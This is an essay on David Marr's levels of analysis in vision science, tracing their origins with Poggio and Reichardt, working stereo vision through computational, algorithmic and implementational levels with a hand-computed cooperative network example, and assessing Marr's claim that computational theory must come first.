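# Marr's levels of analysis and the claim that computational theory must come first

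## The three levels and the problem they were meant to solve

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining any system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer program or a cash register. It separates what the system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. David Marr, a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the scheme in the mid-1970s with Tomaso Poggio, who was then studying the visual system of the fly in Tübingen, Germany. The standard statement is in Marr's book *Vision* (1982), published after he died at 35. Researchers who study brains and artificial intelligence still use the scheme, and they still argue over Marr's further claim that research should begin with what a system computes and why.

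### What single cells had shown by the 1970s

Marr's scheme grew out of a disappointment in brain research. A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, where the signal passes to the next cell. By about 1940, better amplifiers let physiologists record the pulses of a single neuron while showing an animal lights and shapes. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene in which light changes the neuron's firing.

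In 1953 Stephen Kuffler mapped the receptive fields of retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. He found two concentric zones with opposite effects. In some cells light in the centre excites and light in the surround inhibits, and in others the reverse is true. Such a cell fires strongly for a well-placed spot of light but hardly responds to uniform illumination. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel followed the pathway into the visual cortex of cats and monkeys and sorted the cells there into types. Marr (1976) summarised these types in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. Simple cells have long parallel strips of excitation and inhibition, so they prefer a bar or an edge at one orientation, and one can roughly predict their response by adding up the light on each strip. Complex cells also respond to edges and bars, but over a wider area, and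 their response can't be predicted by this simple addition. Hypercomplex cells seem to respond best where an edge or bar ends.

Findings like these gave rise to the idea of a feature detector, a neuron that fires when one particular pattern appears and ignores most other changes, such as those in overall brightness. The favourite example came from the frog's retina, where Horace Barlow found ganglion cells that responded best to a small black disc jerked to and fro. A live frog turns, jumps and snaps at the same disc, and Barlow took the cells for "bug detectors". In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina had five classes of cell, each tuned to a different pattern. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalled that at first he did not believe much of it. By 1972 another group had reported cells in the temporal cortex that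 responded to the shape of a hand.

That year Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, condensed the new outlook into five propositions, which he called dogmas while admitting they were speculative. One held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each representing an event about as complex as those a word can name. The dogma that mattered most to Marr held that describing the activity a nerve cell passes to other cells, and its response to the activity they pass to it, gives "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". It added that nothing else in the brain monitors or controls the cells. On this view, researchers should keep recording from neurons, and they would discover the brain's functions cell by cell.

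### Description without explanation

Marr had believed this too, and his early theory of the cerebellum came out of the same enthusiasm. But as Marr recalled in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of *Vision*, the 1970s brought no discoveries to match those of the previous two decades. Hubel and Wiesel turned to anatomy, and Barlow to psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the stimulus. Nobody had worked out the function of the visual cortex. Marr was arguing for an alternative, and Barlow might have told this history differently, but the complaint Marr drew from it does not depend on its accuracy.

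Suppose a physiologist found a "grandmother cell", a cell that fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view. The finding would show that the cell exists, but not how to build it from the outputs of simple and complex cells or why a brain would have one. Marr held that anyone who understood how the brain detects a hand should be able to program a computer to do it, and the discovery of hand detectors had not enabled anyone to write that program. Physiology and psychophysics described the behaviour of cells and people but did not explain it. In 1976 Marr could still ask "What is area 17 actually doing?" about the primary visual cortex, the region Hubel and Wiesel had become famous for studying.

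Marr had joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973, where people were trying to make computers see, and there he learned how hard it is to find edges in a real photograph. Texture produces many false fragments, shadows change the brightness where no object ends, and the outline that matters may fade in and out along its length or produce no change in brightness at all. Physiologists often described the cells of area 17 as edge detectors, as though finding an edge were simple. Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and later his colleague, wrote in the foreword to the 2010 reissue of Marr's *Vision* that the work on computer vision made it clear that simple cells could not be edge detectors by themselves. Reliable detection needs more elaborate circuitry, and researchers would not know to look for it if they had not tried to solve the problem.

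Marr found a model for a better kind of explanation in Edwin Land and John McCann's work on colour. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both how much the surface reflects and how strongly it is lit, and the problem is how a visual system can separate the two. Land and McCann pointed out that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance changes sharply at the border of an object. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore leaves mostly the effects of the surfaces. Berthold Horn then devised an algorithm for the filtering, and Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might run it. By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr no longer thought this account of colour vision or of the retina was correct, but he valued its form. It started with a problem and a fact about the world that makes the problem solvable, and brought in neurons only at the end, as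 one way of carrying out the method.

### From four levels to three

The division into levels had another source, in Tübingen. Werner Reichardt, a physicist who had gone over to biology, studied how flies steer. He held a fly in place, measured the force with which it tried to turn, and used the measurement to move the scene around it, so that the insect in effect flew through a simulated world. The flies turned towards small dark objects. Reichardt and Poggio described the visual input to this steering with two terms:

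D(ψ) + r(ψ) · dψ/dt

Here ψ is the object's angle in the fly's field of view, and dψ/dt is the rate at which that angle changes. The term D(ψ) keeps the object in the centre of view, and the other term registers its motion. The equations from this work could approximately predict the path of one fly chasing another.

That is a theory of behaviour, but Reichardt also had an algorithm for detecting motion, which he and Bernhard Hassenstein had worked out in the 1950s from experiments on a beetle. The algorithm uses two light sensors that look at neighbouring points. It delays the signal from one, multiplies it by the signal from the other, and averages the result over time. When an edge passes the delayed sensor first, the two signals arrive together and the product is large. When the edge comes from the other side, they arrive at different times and the product is small. Subtracting the output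 of a mirror-image unit makes the result depend more sharply on direction. After 1977 the group looked for the neurons in the fly's brain that do this kind of computation.

Poggio (2012) described how the two lines of work met in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*. A 1976 paper by Poggio and Reichardt had distinguished three levels: single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. That spring, Poggio discussed these levels at length with Marr, who insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio thought Marr was right. The equation for the fly's turning describes what the animal does, but a computational account must also specify what problem the animal solves by doing it. Marr observed that the fly's steering would intercept another fly a few inches away but would fail with an elephant at a hundred yards. The steering's built-in parameters make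 sense once one knows that the target is another fly.

There is some dispute over who deserves the credit. Poggio and Geiger (2011), in *Werner Reichardt*, hold that the approach usually attributed to Marr began with Reichardt, and that Poggio was the link. Their text comes from a speech in honour of a beloved teacher, but the 1976 paper supports their claim about the general idea of studying the same nervous system at several levels. Marr added the computational level. Neither Marr nor Poggio claimed that the idea was wholly new. Marr mentioned Leon Harmon as someone who had said similar things, and Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, also named Herbert Simon. By Poggio's account, Reichardt had wanted researchers to work on all the levels at the same time, but this part of the Tübingen programme was nearly lost in the move to MIT.

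The first joint statement is a memo of May 1976. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. In a working paper of that August Marr gave examples of the lower two. Adders, multipliers and memories are mechanisms, while transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses are hardware. He conceded that the line between algorithm and mechanism was a subtle one, since the choice of either can dictate the other. *Vision* has three levels. Mechanism and hardware have merged, and the middle level now explicitly includes the choice of a representation, meaning a system of symbols for the things that the process works on. Each level answers its own question:

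- The computational level: what does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute for its task?
- The algorithmic level: how does the system represent its input and output, and by what steps does it turn one into the other?
- The implementational level: how do neurons, transistors or other physical parts realise those representations and steps?

An account at the computational level is called a computational theory. It always covers both what is computed and why, but readers tend to remember only the "what".

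### One function, many machines

Marr's example in 1976 was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a signal of N samples x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, with n standing here for N, the contribution of the frequency numbered k is

X(k) = Σ xⱼ · e^(−2πi·jk/N), summed over j from 0 to N − 1

This formula specifies the output for each input but not how to compute it. Calculating it term by term takes about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered halves, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the results. This takes roughly N log₂ N steps, or about ten thousand instead of a million for 1,024 samples. A physicist can avoid the arithmetic by recording the signal as light and dark on a photographic plate and shining a laser through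 it. A lens then spreads the light into a pattern in which each point corresponds to one frequency, and all the frequencies appear at once. The choice of method depends on the equipment, so someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will choose the fast Fourier transform, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will choose the optical method.

The Fourier transform illustrates only the "what", because its formula doesn't show what it is used for. In *Vision*, Marr used a supermarket cash register, which has an obvious purpose. The register adds, so it maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. It adds because addition fits what we expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods should not change the total.

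None of that depends on how the machine represents numbers. It may use decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, or binary digits, in which thirty-seven is 100101, carrying when a sum exceeds 1. The choice matters because decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to recognize, binary makes powers of two easy to recognize, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The level below is the hardware. Toothed wheels with ten positions can hold decimal digits, and so can a chip, although binary suits electronic circuits better. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may well be following the same algorithm as the transistors in the shop's machine.

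Many algorithms can compute one function, and many kinds of hardware can run one algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Marr also had a biological example, the retina, which he argued computes, at least in part and roughly, the function ∇²G ∗ I. This function blurs the image I with a bell-shaped weighting G and measures how sharply the brightness curves at each point. The two steps combine into a single weighting whose centre and surround have opposite signs, which is the shape of the receptive fields Kuffler had found. Graham Nudd at Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that computed the same function at television speed. The chip and the retina have the same description at the computational level, although they are physically very different.

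The levels constrain each other. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, because its wiring can grow in three dimensions, and this favours algorithms that do many things in parallel. But the levels are only loosely coupled, so a given fact may need explaining at one level more than at another. The physical machinery mostly explains the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip back and forth in depth, presumably because some network in the brain has two stable states. Marr thought few people would be satisfied with that explanation alone, since it leaves out that the drawing is a correct picture of two different cubes.

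### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Marr's levels are levels of analysis that all concern the same object, though readers often mistake them for a ranking by size. Synapse, neuron, circuit and brain are levels of organisation, in which each item is part of the next. An algorithm does not consist of transistors in the way that a circuit consists of neurons, and the computational level is no larger than the implementational one. One can apply all three of Marr's levels at any scale. For a single ganglion cell, one can ask what it computes from the light in its receptive field and why that is useful, what steps it follows, and which synapses and membranes carry out those steps. One can ask the same questions about the whole retina.

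The founders are partly to blame for the confusion between levels of analysis and levels of scale. Reichardt and Poggio's scheme ran from the whole animal down to the single cell, and Poggio was still writing of "levels of organization" in 2012. Marr introduced the idea of levels with a contrast of scale, noting that one does not describe the temperature and pressure of a bottle of gas particle by particle. Two of the four levels proposed in 1976, the adder and the transistor, also differ mainly in size.

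The distinction between levels of analysis and levels of organisation explains Marr's disagreement with Barlow. Barlow had recommended studying interactions between cells, and nothing much larger or smaller. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, and that their activity is what perception ultimately corresponds to. He objected that the dogma left out the computational level, not that its scale was too small. A physiologist who recorded from ten thousand neurons instead of one would have moved up a level of organisation, but would still have to answer the question about area 17.

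Marr added to this scheme the claim that the computational level matters most and should be worked out first, because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it. He said this bluntly in 1976 and again in the first chapter of *Vision*. In the book's closing synopsis, however, he wrote that he had stressed the computational level because others had neglected it, and that he did not regard it as inherently more important than the other two.

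## Stereo vision worked through the three levels

Marr's fullest worked example is stereo vision, the ability to see depth by using both eyes together. Human eyes sit about 6 cm apart, so the image of an object falls at a slightly different place on each retina. This difference in position is the binocular disparity. For eyes a distance b apart, the disparities of two points straight ahead, at distances z₁ and z₂, differ by roughly

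b · (1/z₁ − 1/z₂)

in radians. For points 1 m and 1.1 m away, that comes to about a third of a degree.

The geometry is easy once we know which points in the left and right images come from the same spot in the world. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, divided the task into three steps: pick a location on a surface in one image, find the same location in the other image, and measure the disparity. The second step is the hard part, and vision researchers call it the correspondence problem.

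### Depth without objects

People can match the left and right images without first recognising objects in them, such as a cup that appears in both. Béla Julesz showed this in 1960 with the random-dot stereogram. To make one, Julesz filled a grid with random dots, copied it, shifted a central square of dots a few places sideways in the copy, and filled the gap with fresh random dots. Either picture alone looks like noise, and neither contains an outline or an object to recognise. Yet when each eye views one of them, a square appears to float in front of the background or behind it.

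The same pictures show how hard the matching is, because every dot looks like every other. Four dots in each eye's view allow sixteen pairs, of which four are correct and twelve are what Marr and Poggio called false targets. With no further rule, any of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets of these pairs could be the answer. Requiring each dot to have exactly one partner still leaves 24 ways to pair them. For each of the 24, four specks placed where the lines of sight cross would produce exactly the same two images, so the images alone cannot determine which pairing is correct.

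### Two facts about the world

The missing information has to come from somewhere else, and Marr and Poggio took it from physics. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter is cohesive, and it forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Each of these facts is a constraint in Marr's sense, a general truth that a visual system can assume in order to pick one answer from many. Each gives a rule for matching:

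- Uniqueness: an item in either image has at most one disparity.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

If each of the four dots has a partner, the uniqueness constraint leaves 24 possible pairings, and the continuity constraint favours the one in which all four dots have the same disparity.

The rules only follow from the facts if each item in the image corresponds to one definite place on a surface. The brightness of a single point doesn't guarantee this. In an image of a goldfish in a bowl, many points get light from both the fish and the glass, so they have no single depth. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from the fish, the glass or a reflection alone. Marr and Poggio therefore proposed matching edges, line ends and blobs, and rejected methods that compare raw brightness across the two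 images. Stereograms made a convenient first test because their dots are already suitable items to match.

This is the computational theory. It specifies what the system computes (a disparity for each item, subject to the two rules) and why the result is usually correct (the rules hold for most surfaces). Poggio argued in 1981 that such results should be as permanent as those in physics, since they rest on the physical world and on how images form. But they are only as general as their assumptions. The goldfish bowl can also violate continuity, because where a viewer sees one surface through another, neighbouring items can alternate between two depths.

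### The 1976 algorithm

To turn the rules into a procedure, take one horizontal row of each image. Draw a line of sight from the left eye through each of its dots, do the same for the right eye, and place a cell wherever two lines cross. Each cell stands for one possible match, and switching it on means accepting that match. Cells that stand for the same disparity at nearby positions excite each other, which implements continuity. Cells on the same line of sight inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness, since two of them would give one dot two disparities. Every cell then updates its state repeatedly by the same equation:

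C⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(x, y, d) = σ[ Σ_S C⁽ⁿ⁾(x′, y′, d′) − ε · Σ_O C⁽ⁿ⁾(x′, y′, d′) + C⁽⁰⁾(x, y, d) ]

- C⁽ⁿ⁾(x, y, d) is the state, 1 for on and 0 for off, of the cell for position (x, y) and disparity d after n updates.
- S is the set of cells at nearby positions with the same disparity d, so the first sum counts the support for the match.
- O is the set of other cells on the two lines of sight that cross at this cell, so the second sum counts the alternatives still in play.
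- ε is the strength of the inhibition.
- C⁽⁰⁾(x, y, d) is the initial state, 1 wherever both images have a dot and 0 elsewhere. It includes all the false targets, and it keeps later states tied to the images.
- σ is a threshold function. It gives 1 if the total in the brackets is at least θ, and 0 if it is less.

Marr and Poggio called such an algorithm cooperative because purely local interactions produce order across the whole network. Marr stressed that the pattern of excitation and inhibition comes from the matching problem, not from facts about neurons or synapses.

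### Two updates by hand

Suppose the left eye's row has dots at positions 1, 2, 3 and 5. The surface is flat with a disparity of 1, so the right eye's row has dots at 2, 3, 4 and 6. To keep the sums short, this example includes only the cells for the sixteen pairs of dots. A cell gets support from other active cells with the same disparity if their left-eye dots are at most two places from its own. Let ε = 0.25 and θ = 1.

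All sixteen cells start in the on state. Each shares its two lines of sight with six others, so each receives inhibition of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and each gets 1 from its own initial state. The total for a cell is therefore its number of supporters minus 0.5. The correct matches are in bold:

| | Right dot 2 | Right dot 3 | Right dot 4 | Right dot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dot 1 | **1.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
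| Left dot 2 | 0.5 | **1.5** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left dot 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **2.5** | 0.5 |
| Left dot 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

The pair of left dot 3 and right dot 4, for example, has three supporters: the correct matches for left dots 1, 2 and 5. The false pair of left dot 3 and right dot 3 has a disparity of 0 and only one supporter, the pair of left dot 2 and right dot 2. Only three totals reach the threshold of 1. All twelve false matches switch off, but so does the correct match for left dot 5, which is at the end of the row and has only one neighbour in range.

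The second update corrects the error. The match for left dot 5 still has one supporter, and no active cell remains on either of its lines of sight, so its total is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and it switches back on. Each false match now has no supporters and at least one active cell on its lines of sight, so its total is at most 0 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.75 and it stays off. A third update leaves every cell unchanged.

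Two updates suffice for a toy row, but it isn't obvious that a large network of this kind should settle at all. Marr, Poggio and Günther Palm worked on the question and found the equations about as hard to analyse as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce unpredictable patterns. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, credits John Hopfield with the explanation, published in 1982. The connections are symmetric: if one cell excites or inhibits another, the other does the same in return and with equal strength. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 for two cells that support each other, −ε for two cells on a common line of sight, and 0 for all other pairs. Then the quantity

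E = −½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Cᵢ Cⱼ − Σᵢ (Cᵢ⁽⁰⁾ − θ) · Cᵢ

can never rise when cells update one at a time, so the network must come to rest at a low point. In the example, where all the cells update together, E falls from 4 to −3 and then to −4.

The real network used two-dimensional images and seven disparities, from −3 to +3. Its supporting neighbourhood was five cells across, with ε = 2.0 and θ = 3.0. Given a stereogram with dots at half the positions, it recovered a stepped shape like an upside-down wedding cake in 14 updates, and filled in depth where there were no dots. When Marr and Poggio let the threshold adjust to the overall level of activity, the network could handle stereograms with dots at only 5 percent of positions.

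P. Dev and J. I. Nelson had each published a similar network in 1975. Marr and Poggio objected that neither had first stated the matching problem precisely. As a result, they argued, the inhibition in those networks ran between the wrong cells, and the networks apparently failed to find satisfactory matches. In this case a computational theory changed how a network was wired, although the criticism of the older networks comes from their competitors.

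### From the network to neurons

Marr and Poggio listed four things physiologists should find if the brain ran this algorithm: many neurons sharply tuned to particular disparities and fairly insensitive to the kind of feature being matched; these neurons arranged by disparity in layers, stripes or columns; mutual excitation within each layer; and mutual inhibition between layers along the two lines of sight.

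As the review *Neural circuits for binocular vision* recounts, Barlow and colleagues had already discovered neurons tuned to disparity in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1, which Marr called area 17) in 1967. A cell responded strongly when a stimulus was in the right place for both eyes, and a misplaced image in one eye could cancel the response to a well-placed image in the other. But Marr and Poggio did not think the evidence showed that there were many narrow tunings. The cells might instead form three broad pools, for things nearer than the point where the eyes converge, farther than it, or at about the same distance. With only three pools, there would be few false targets to eliminate and little need for a cooperative network. They left the question to physiologists. In the working paper of that August, Marr added that the theory had the correct form and would be valuable for that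 even if it proved false.

### A second algorithm for the same theory

Marr and Poggio gave up on their cooperative algorithm as an account of human vision within three years. *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) listed findings that the cooperative algorithms of the time could not explain. Eye movements matter a great deal to human stereo vision, yet a cooperative network can in principle work without them. Some people still see depth when one of the two images is 15 percent larger than the other, or badly out of focus. Without moving their eyes, people can fuse the two images only over a small range of disparities, roughly 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), so elaborate machinery for rejecting false targets seemed unnecessary. Nobody had shown that any of these algorithms worked on natural images. According to Sejnowski, Marr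 also came to feel that repeated updating was too slow for a visual system that interprets most images so quickly.

The new algorithm avoids most false targets instead of eliminating them afterwards. Matching only coarse features produces few false targets but gives a crude measure of depth. Fine features give a precise measure, but the system can search only a small range of disparities when matching them. The algorithm therefore matches coarse features first and then moves to finer ones.

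1. Filter each image with bar-shaped masks, each with an excitatory strip and inhibitory flanks like a simple cell's receptive field. At every point there are four sizes and about twelve orientations.
2. In each filtered image, find the zero-crossings, the places where the filtered value changes sign. These roughly mark edges. Find the ends of lines as well.
3. Match zero-crossings that have the same sign and come from masks of the same size and orientation, over disparities up to about w either way, where w is the width of the mask's central strip.
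4. Use the matches from large masks to turn the eyes inwards or outwards until the small masks are within range.
5. Store the depths found so far in a memory that Marr called the 2½-D sketch, a map of the visible surfaces as seen from the viewer's position.

Step 3 works because filtering spaces out the zero-crossings. Marr and Poggio calculated that even in an image of pure noise, the chance of finding another zero-crossing of the same sign within a distance w of the correct one is under 5 percent. A search of w/2 in either direction will find only the correct match about 95 percent of the time. If the search covers the full w in either direction, about half the matches are unambiguous. Most of the others have two candidates, one nearer than the point where the eyes converge and one farther, and the algorithm picks the candidate on the same side as the unambiguous neighbours.

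The calculation also predicts that, at the centre of gaze, the largest masks should allow fusion up to about 12 minutes of arc. Measurements with small flashed lines had put the limit at 10 to 14. The account of eye movements explains an odd result from John Frisby and colleagues. People were quick to see a stereogram of a spiral staircase but took a long time over one with two flat planes, although both covered a similar range of depth. Disparity changes gradually along the staircase and can guide the eyes all the way, but nothing guides them between the two planes, so they have to search.

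The computational theory did not change. The 1979 paper restates both constraints in almost the same words as the 1976 paper, then shows where the new algorithm uses them. The algorithm relies on uniqueness when it accepts, without further checks, a match that is the only candidate from one eye's point of view. It relies on continuity when it uses neighbouring matches to resolve an ambiguous one, and when it assumes that a coarse match will bring the fine masks into register over a whole patch. One computational theory therefore had two quite different algorithms within three years, a clear case of multiple realisability. The theory gave no basis for choosing between them, so Marr and Poggio chose on psychophysical evidence.

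Eric Grimson programmed the new algorithm, and it worked on pairs of natural images. He kept revising it, and *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm* (Grimson, 1984) reports changes prompted by further psychophysical experiments and by trials on aerial photographs. Marr and Poggio were now more guarded about neurons. They marked each prediction with up to three stars, where three meant that the theory would be disproved if the prediction failed. They gave three stars to several psychophysical predictions but to none about neurons, because many different mechanisms could carry out the same process.

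### What recordings from the cortex found

The account of V1 that physiologists came to use owes little to either algorithm. Izumi Ohzawa, Gregory DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman proposed the disparity energy model in 1990, from recordings of complex cells in the cat. As *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* describes it, the model starts with two striped filters for each eye, identical except that the stripes of one are a quarter of a cycle out of step with those of the other. Call their outputs L₁ and L₂ for the left eye and R₁ and R₂ for the right. The model cell adds the outputs across the eyes, squares each sum and adds the squares:

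(L₁ + R₁)² + (L₂ + R₂)² = L₁² + L₂² + R₁² + R₂² + 2(L₁R₁ + L₂R₂)

Each of the first four terms on the right-hand side depends on only one eye. The last term is large when the two eyes' patches look alike at the cell's preferred disparity, so the cell in effect measures the correlation between them. A false target whose patches happen to look alike will drive the cell just as a true match does.

If an experimenter swaps black and white in one eye's image, R₁ and R₂ change sign, and so does the last term of the formula. The cell should then respond least at the disparity it normally prefers. *A Single Mechanism Can Account for Human Perception of Depth* notes that Ohzawa and colleagues saw this inversion with line patterns in the cat, and that Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker saw it with random dots in macaque V1, though the inverted responses are weaker than the model predicts. People usually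 see no depth in such dot patterns. V1 cells therefore signal matches that people don't perceive, so they can't by themselves have solved the correspondence problem.

Later visual areas come closer to solving the correspondence problem. *Neural architectures for stereo vision* (Parker, Smith and Krug, 2016) reviews evidence that responses to these contrast-reversed patterns fade as signals move beyond V1. *The Disparity Tuning Symmetry Explains the Degree of Solving the Correspondence Problem* (Yoshioka, Doi and colleagues, 2019) reports that neurons in area V4 came nearer to a solution than neurons in area MT, also called V5. MT still matters for perception, since injecting a small electrical current there can bias a monkey's judgement of depth.

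Physiological evidence has supported the 1976 network better than Marr and Poggio might have expected after 1979. Cells with similar disparity preferences cluster in MT, in domains about 1 mm across. Samonds, Potetz and Lee reported the most direct test of the connections in *Neurophysiological Evidence of Cooperative Mechanisms for Stereo Computation*. They recorded from 112 neurons in V1 of two awake macaques while the animals viewed moving random-dot surfaces at eleven disparities, and measured how much more often pairs of neurons fired together than their individual rates would produce. Of 99 pairs in which both neurons had clear disparity tuning, 27 showed a significant correlation, and most of those 27 had similar preferences.

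Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the surface appeared, correlation peaked at the disparities to which the cells responded least, just as their firing dropped, which suggests that both cells were receiving the same inhibition. Between 250 and 350 milliseconds, it peaked at the disparity to which both responded most, which suggests mutual excitation. Samonds and colleagues interpreted this as local inhibition removing gross mismatches, followed by long-range cooperation that refines the estimate. A fuller study, *Cooperative and competitive interactions facilitate stereo computations in macaque primary visual cortex* (Samonds, Potetz and Lee, 2009), draws the same conclusion.

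This is good evidence for roughly the right kind of cooperation and competition, but not for the whole circuit. Correlated firing is an indirect sign of connections, and these correlations were broad enough in time to fit many different circuits. All the surfaces were flat and faced the animal, so the experiment could not test what happens on slopes. It also did not isolate inhibition along the two lines of sight, which Marr and Poggio said their predecessors had got wrong.

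### Learned models and new hardware

Researchers have since obtained disparity detectors by training instead of wiring in the rules by hand. In 1988, Ning Qian and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on random-dot stereograms of transparent surfaces, where neighbouring dots lie at different depths. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* derives its detectors from the statistics of natural image pairs. In *Luminance, Colour, Viewpoint and Border Enhanced Disparity Energy Model*, Martins, Rodrigues and du Buf (2015) trained a population of model cells to decode disparity from the cells' responses alone, reasoning that a brain has no access to the parameters a modeller would write into the equations. The correspondence problem is the same in all these cases, but the system's assumptions about surfaces now have to come from the training examples.

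Engineers have also gone back to the 1976 design. In *A spiking neural network model of 3D perception*, Osswald, Ieng and colleagues (2017) rebuilt it from model neurons that send brief pulses, with input from cameras whose pixels signal only when the brightness changes. Because matching pulses must arrive at nearly the same time, the network can also use timing to decide which ones belong together. In a scene of two people walking past each other, 96 percent of its matches were correct. Osswald and colleagues then ran the critical part of the network on a chip with 256 analogue silicon neurons. Circuits on a common line of sight inhibit each other to enforce uniqueness, much as in Marr and Poggio's design.

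### Which parts survived

The computational theory has lasted best. Physiologists still frame their experiments around the correspondence problem, and the uniqueness and continuity constraints still guide network design, though transparency is the known exception to continuity. But the theory describes what stereo vision as a whole achieves, and anyone who took it as a description of V1 would have been misled.

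At the algorithmic level, the evidence is mixed. Recordings support cooperation between cells, but the evidence is against the claim that the brain extracts edges before matching them, at least in V1. In 1979 Marr and Poggio argued that a system cannot match the raw outputs of its filters, because these do not correspond to definite features on a surface. Yet a cell that fits the energy model combines those same raw outputs, and the cortex seems to deal with the resulting false matches later.

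The implementational level is the least settled. *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1*, which reports simultaneous imaging of thousands of V1 neurons in three awake macaques, still describes how these neurons combine the two eyes' signals as poorly understood. In 1976 Marr called the work on stereo vision a complete analysis, from the structure of the computation down to predictions about neurons. Five years later Poggio wrote that nobody had analysed any part of vision at all the levels, and that remains true of stereo vision.

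## The argument that a theory of the task must come first

Marr argued for the priority claim in two short passages, one in the working paper of August 1976 and the other in *Vision*. Neither sets out its steps. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The levels are only loosely coupled, so researchers can study what a system computes without first settling how it does so or in what hardware.
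2. The computations behind perception depend more on the problem they solve than on the hardware that carries them out.
3. An algorithm is easier to understand from the nature of the problem than from the mechanism that embodies it.
4. The study of neurons alone can reveal how they behave, but not why they behave that way.

From these Marr concluded that the computational level comes first.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) introduced premise 3 as another way of phrasing premise 2, but one can be true without the other. Premise 2 is about what shaped the system, while premise 3 is about what is quickest for the researcher. A key's shape depends on the lock, yet someone who has the key and has never seen the lock will learn the key's shape faster by measuring it. Premise 3 holds only if stating the problem is easier than working back from the mechanism. This was plausible for brains in 1976, when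 physiologists mostly recorded from one cell at a time. Even so, Marr conceded that algorithms and mechanisms are "empirically more accessible" than computations.

Premise 3 is also in tension with Marr's statement in the working paper that the algorithm depends on both the computation and the mechanisms available. If so, knowing the problem narrows the choice of algorithm but can't settle it. For example, the computational theory of stereo vision was not enough to choose between Marr and Poggio's two algorithms.

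### Three meanings of "first"

The conclusion is ambiguous, because a level can come first in at least three ways:

- It may be the most important level.
- It may be necessary for explanation, so that no account of the system is complete without it.
- It may be the earliest in the order of research.

Premise 2 is Marr's reason for calling the computational level the most important, though he added the qualification "from an information-processing point of view". Importance depends on what one wants to know. A doctor who wants to stop epileptic seizures needs facts about neurons, whatever those neurons compute. In the closing synopsis of *Vision*, Marr gave up the reading on which the computational level is the most important, and Poggio had already disowned it on Marr's behalf in 1981.

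Premise 4 implies that the computational level is necessary for explanation, and Marr never wavered on this point. "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons," he wrote in the dialogue that ends *Vision*. One also has to understand uniqueness, continuity, and the theorem that a match obeying such rules is the physically correct one. He saw a practical benefit too. When early AI researchers treated a program as a theory of its task, they often had no way to find out whether it could handle a new case except to run it. But a theory of the task can be necessary for explanation without coming first, since it could arrive last and complete the explanation just as well.

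The claim about the order of research needs premises 1 and 3. Loose coupling makes it possible to start at the top, and premise 3 makes it efficient. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the further reason that people have to know what an algorithm should do before they can devise it. This is true of a programmer, but a physiologist studies an algorithm that already runs in the animal, and could in principle trace its steps before learning its purpose. Marr answered in *Vision* that such inferences from neurons need extreme caution until the researcher knows what information the system has to represent.

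Marr applied the rule harshly to psychology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had modelled human problem solving with production systems, sets of if-then rules that act on a short-term memory. Marr considered it a waste of time to study human performance this way, because it meant studying a mechanism instead of a problem. He had the same complaint about work on long-term memory. Psychologists could report that two memories were associated, but they couldn't explain why until someone had identified a problem that requires a memory organised that way.

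### Feathers and gases

Marr's best-known argument for premise 4 compares neurons with feathers. Nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, but the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense to someone who understands aerodynamics. Barlow, a physiologist whose dogma Marr later criticised for leaving out the computational level, had made the same argument with almost the same comparison two decades earlier, in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). A wing, he wrote, would be "a most mystifying structure" to anyone who did not know that birds fly. An anatomist could note its smooth covering of feathers, powerful muscles, strength and lightness, and still not learn what it was for. Barlow thought that the study of the senses might be at a similar point.

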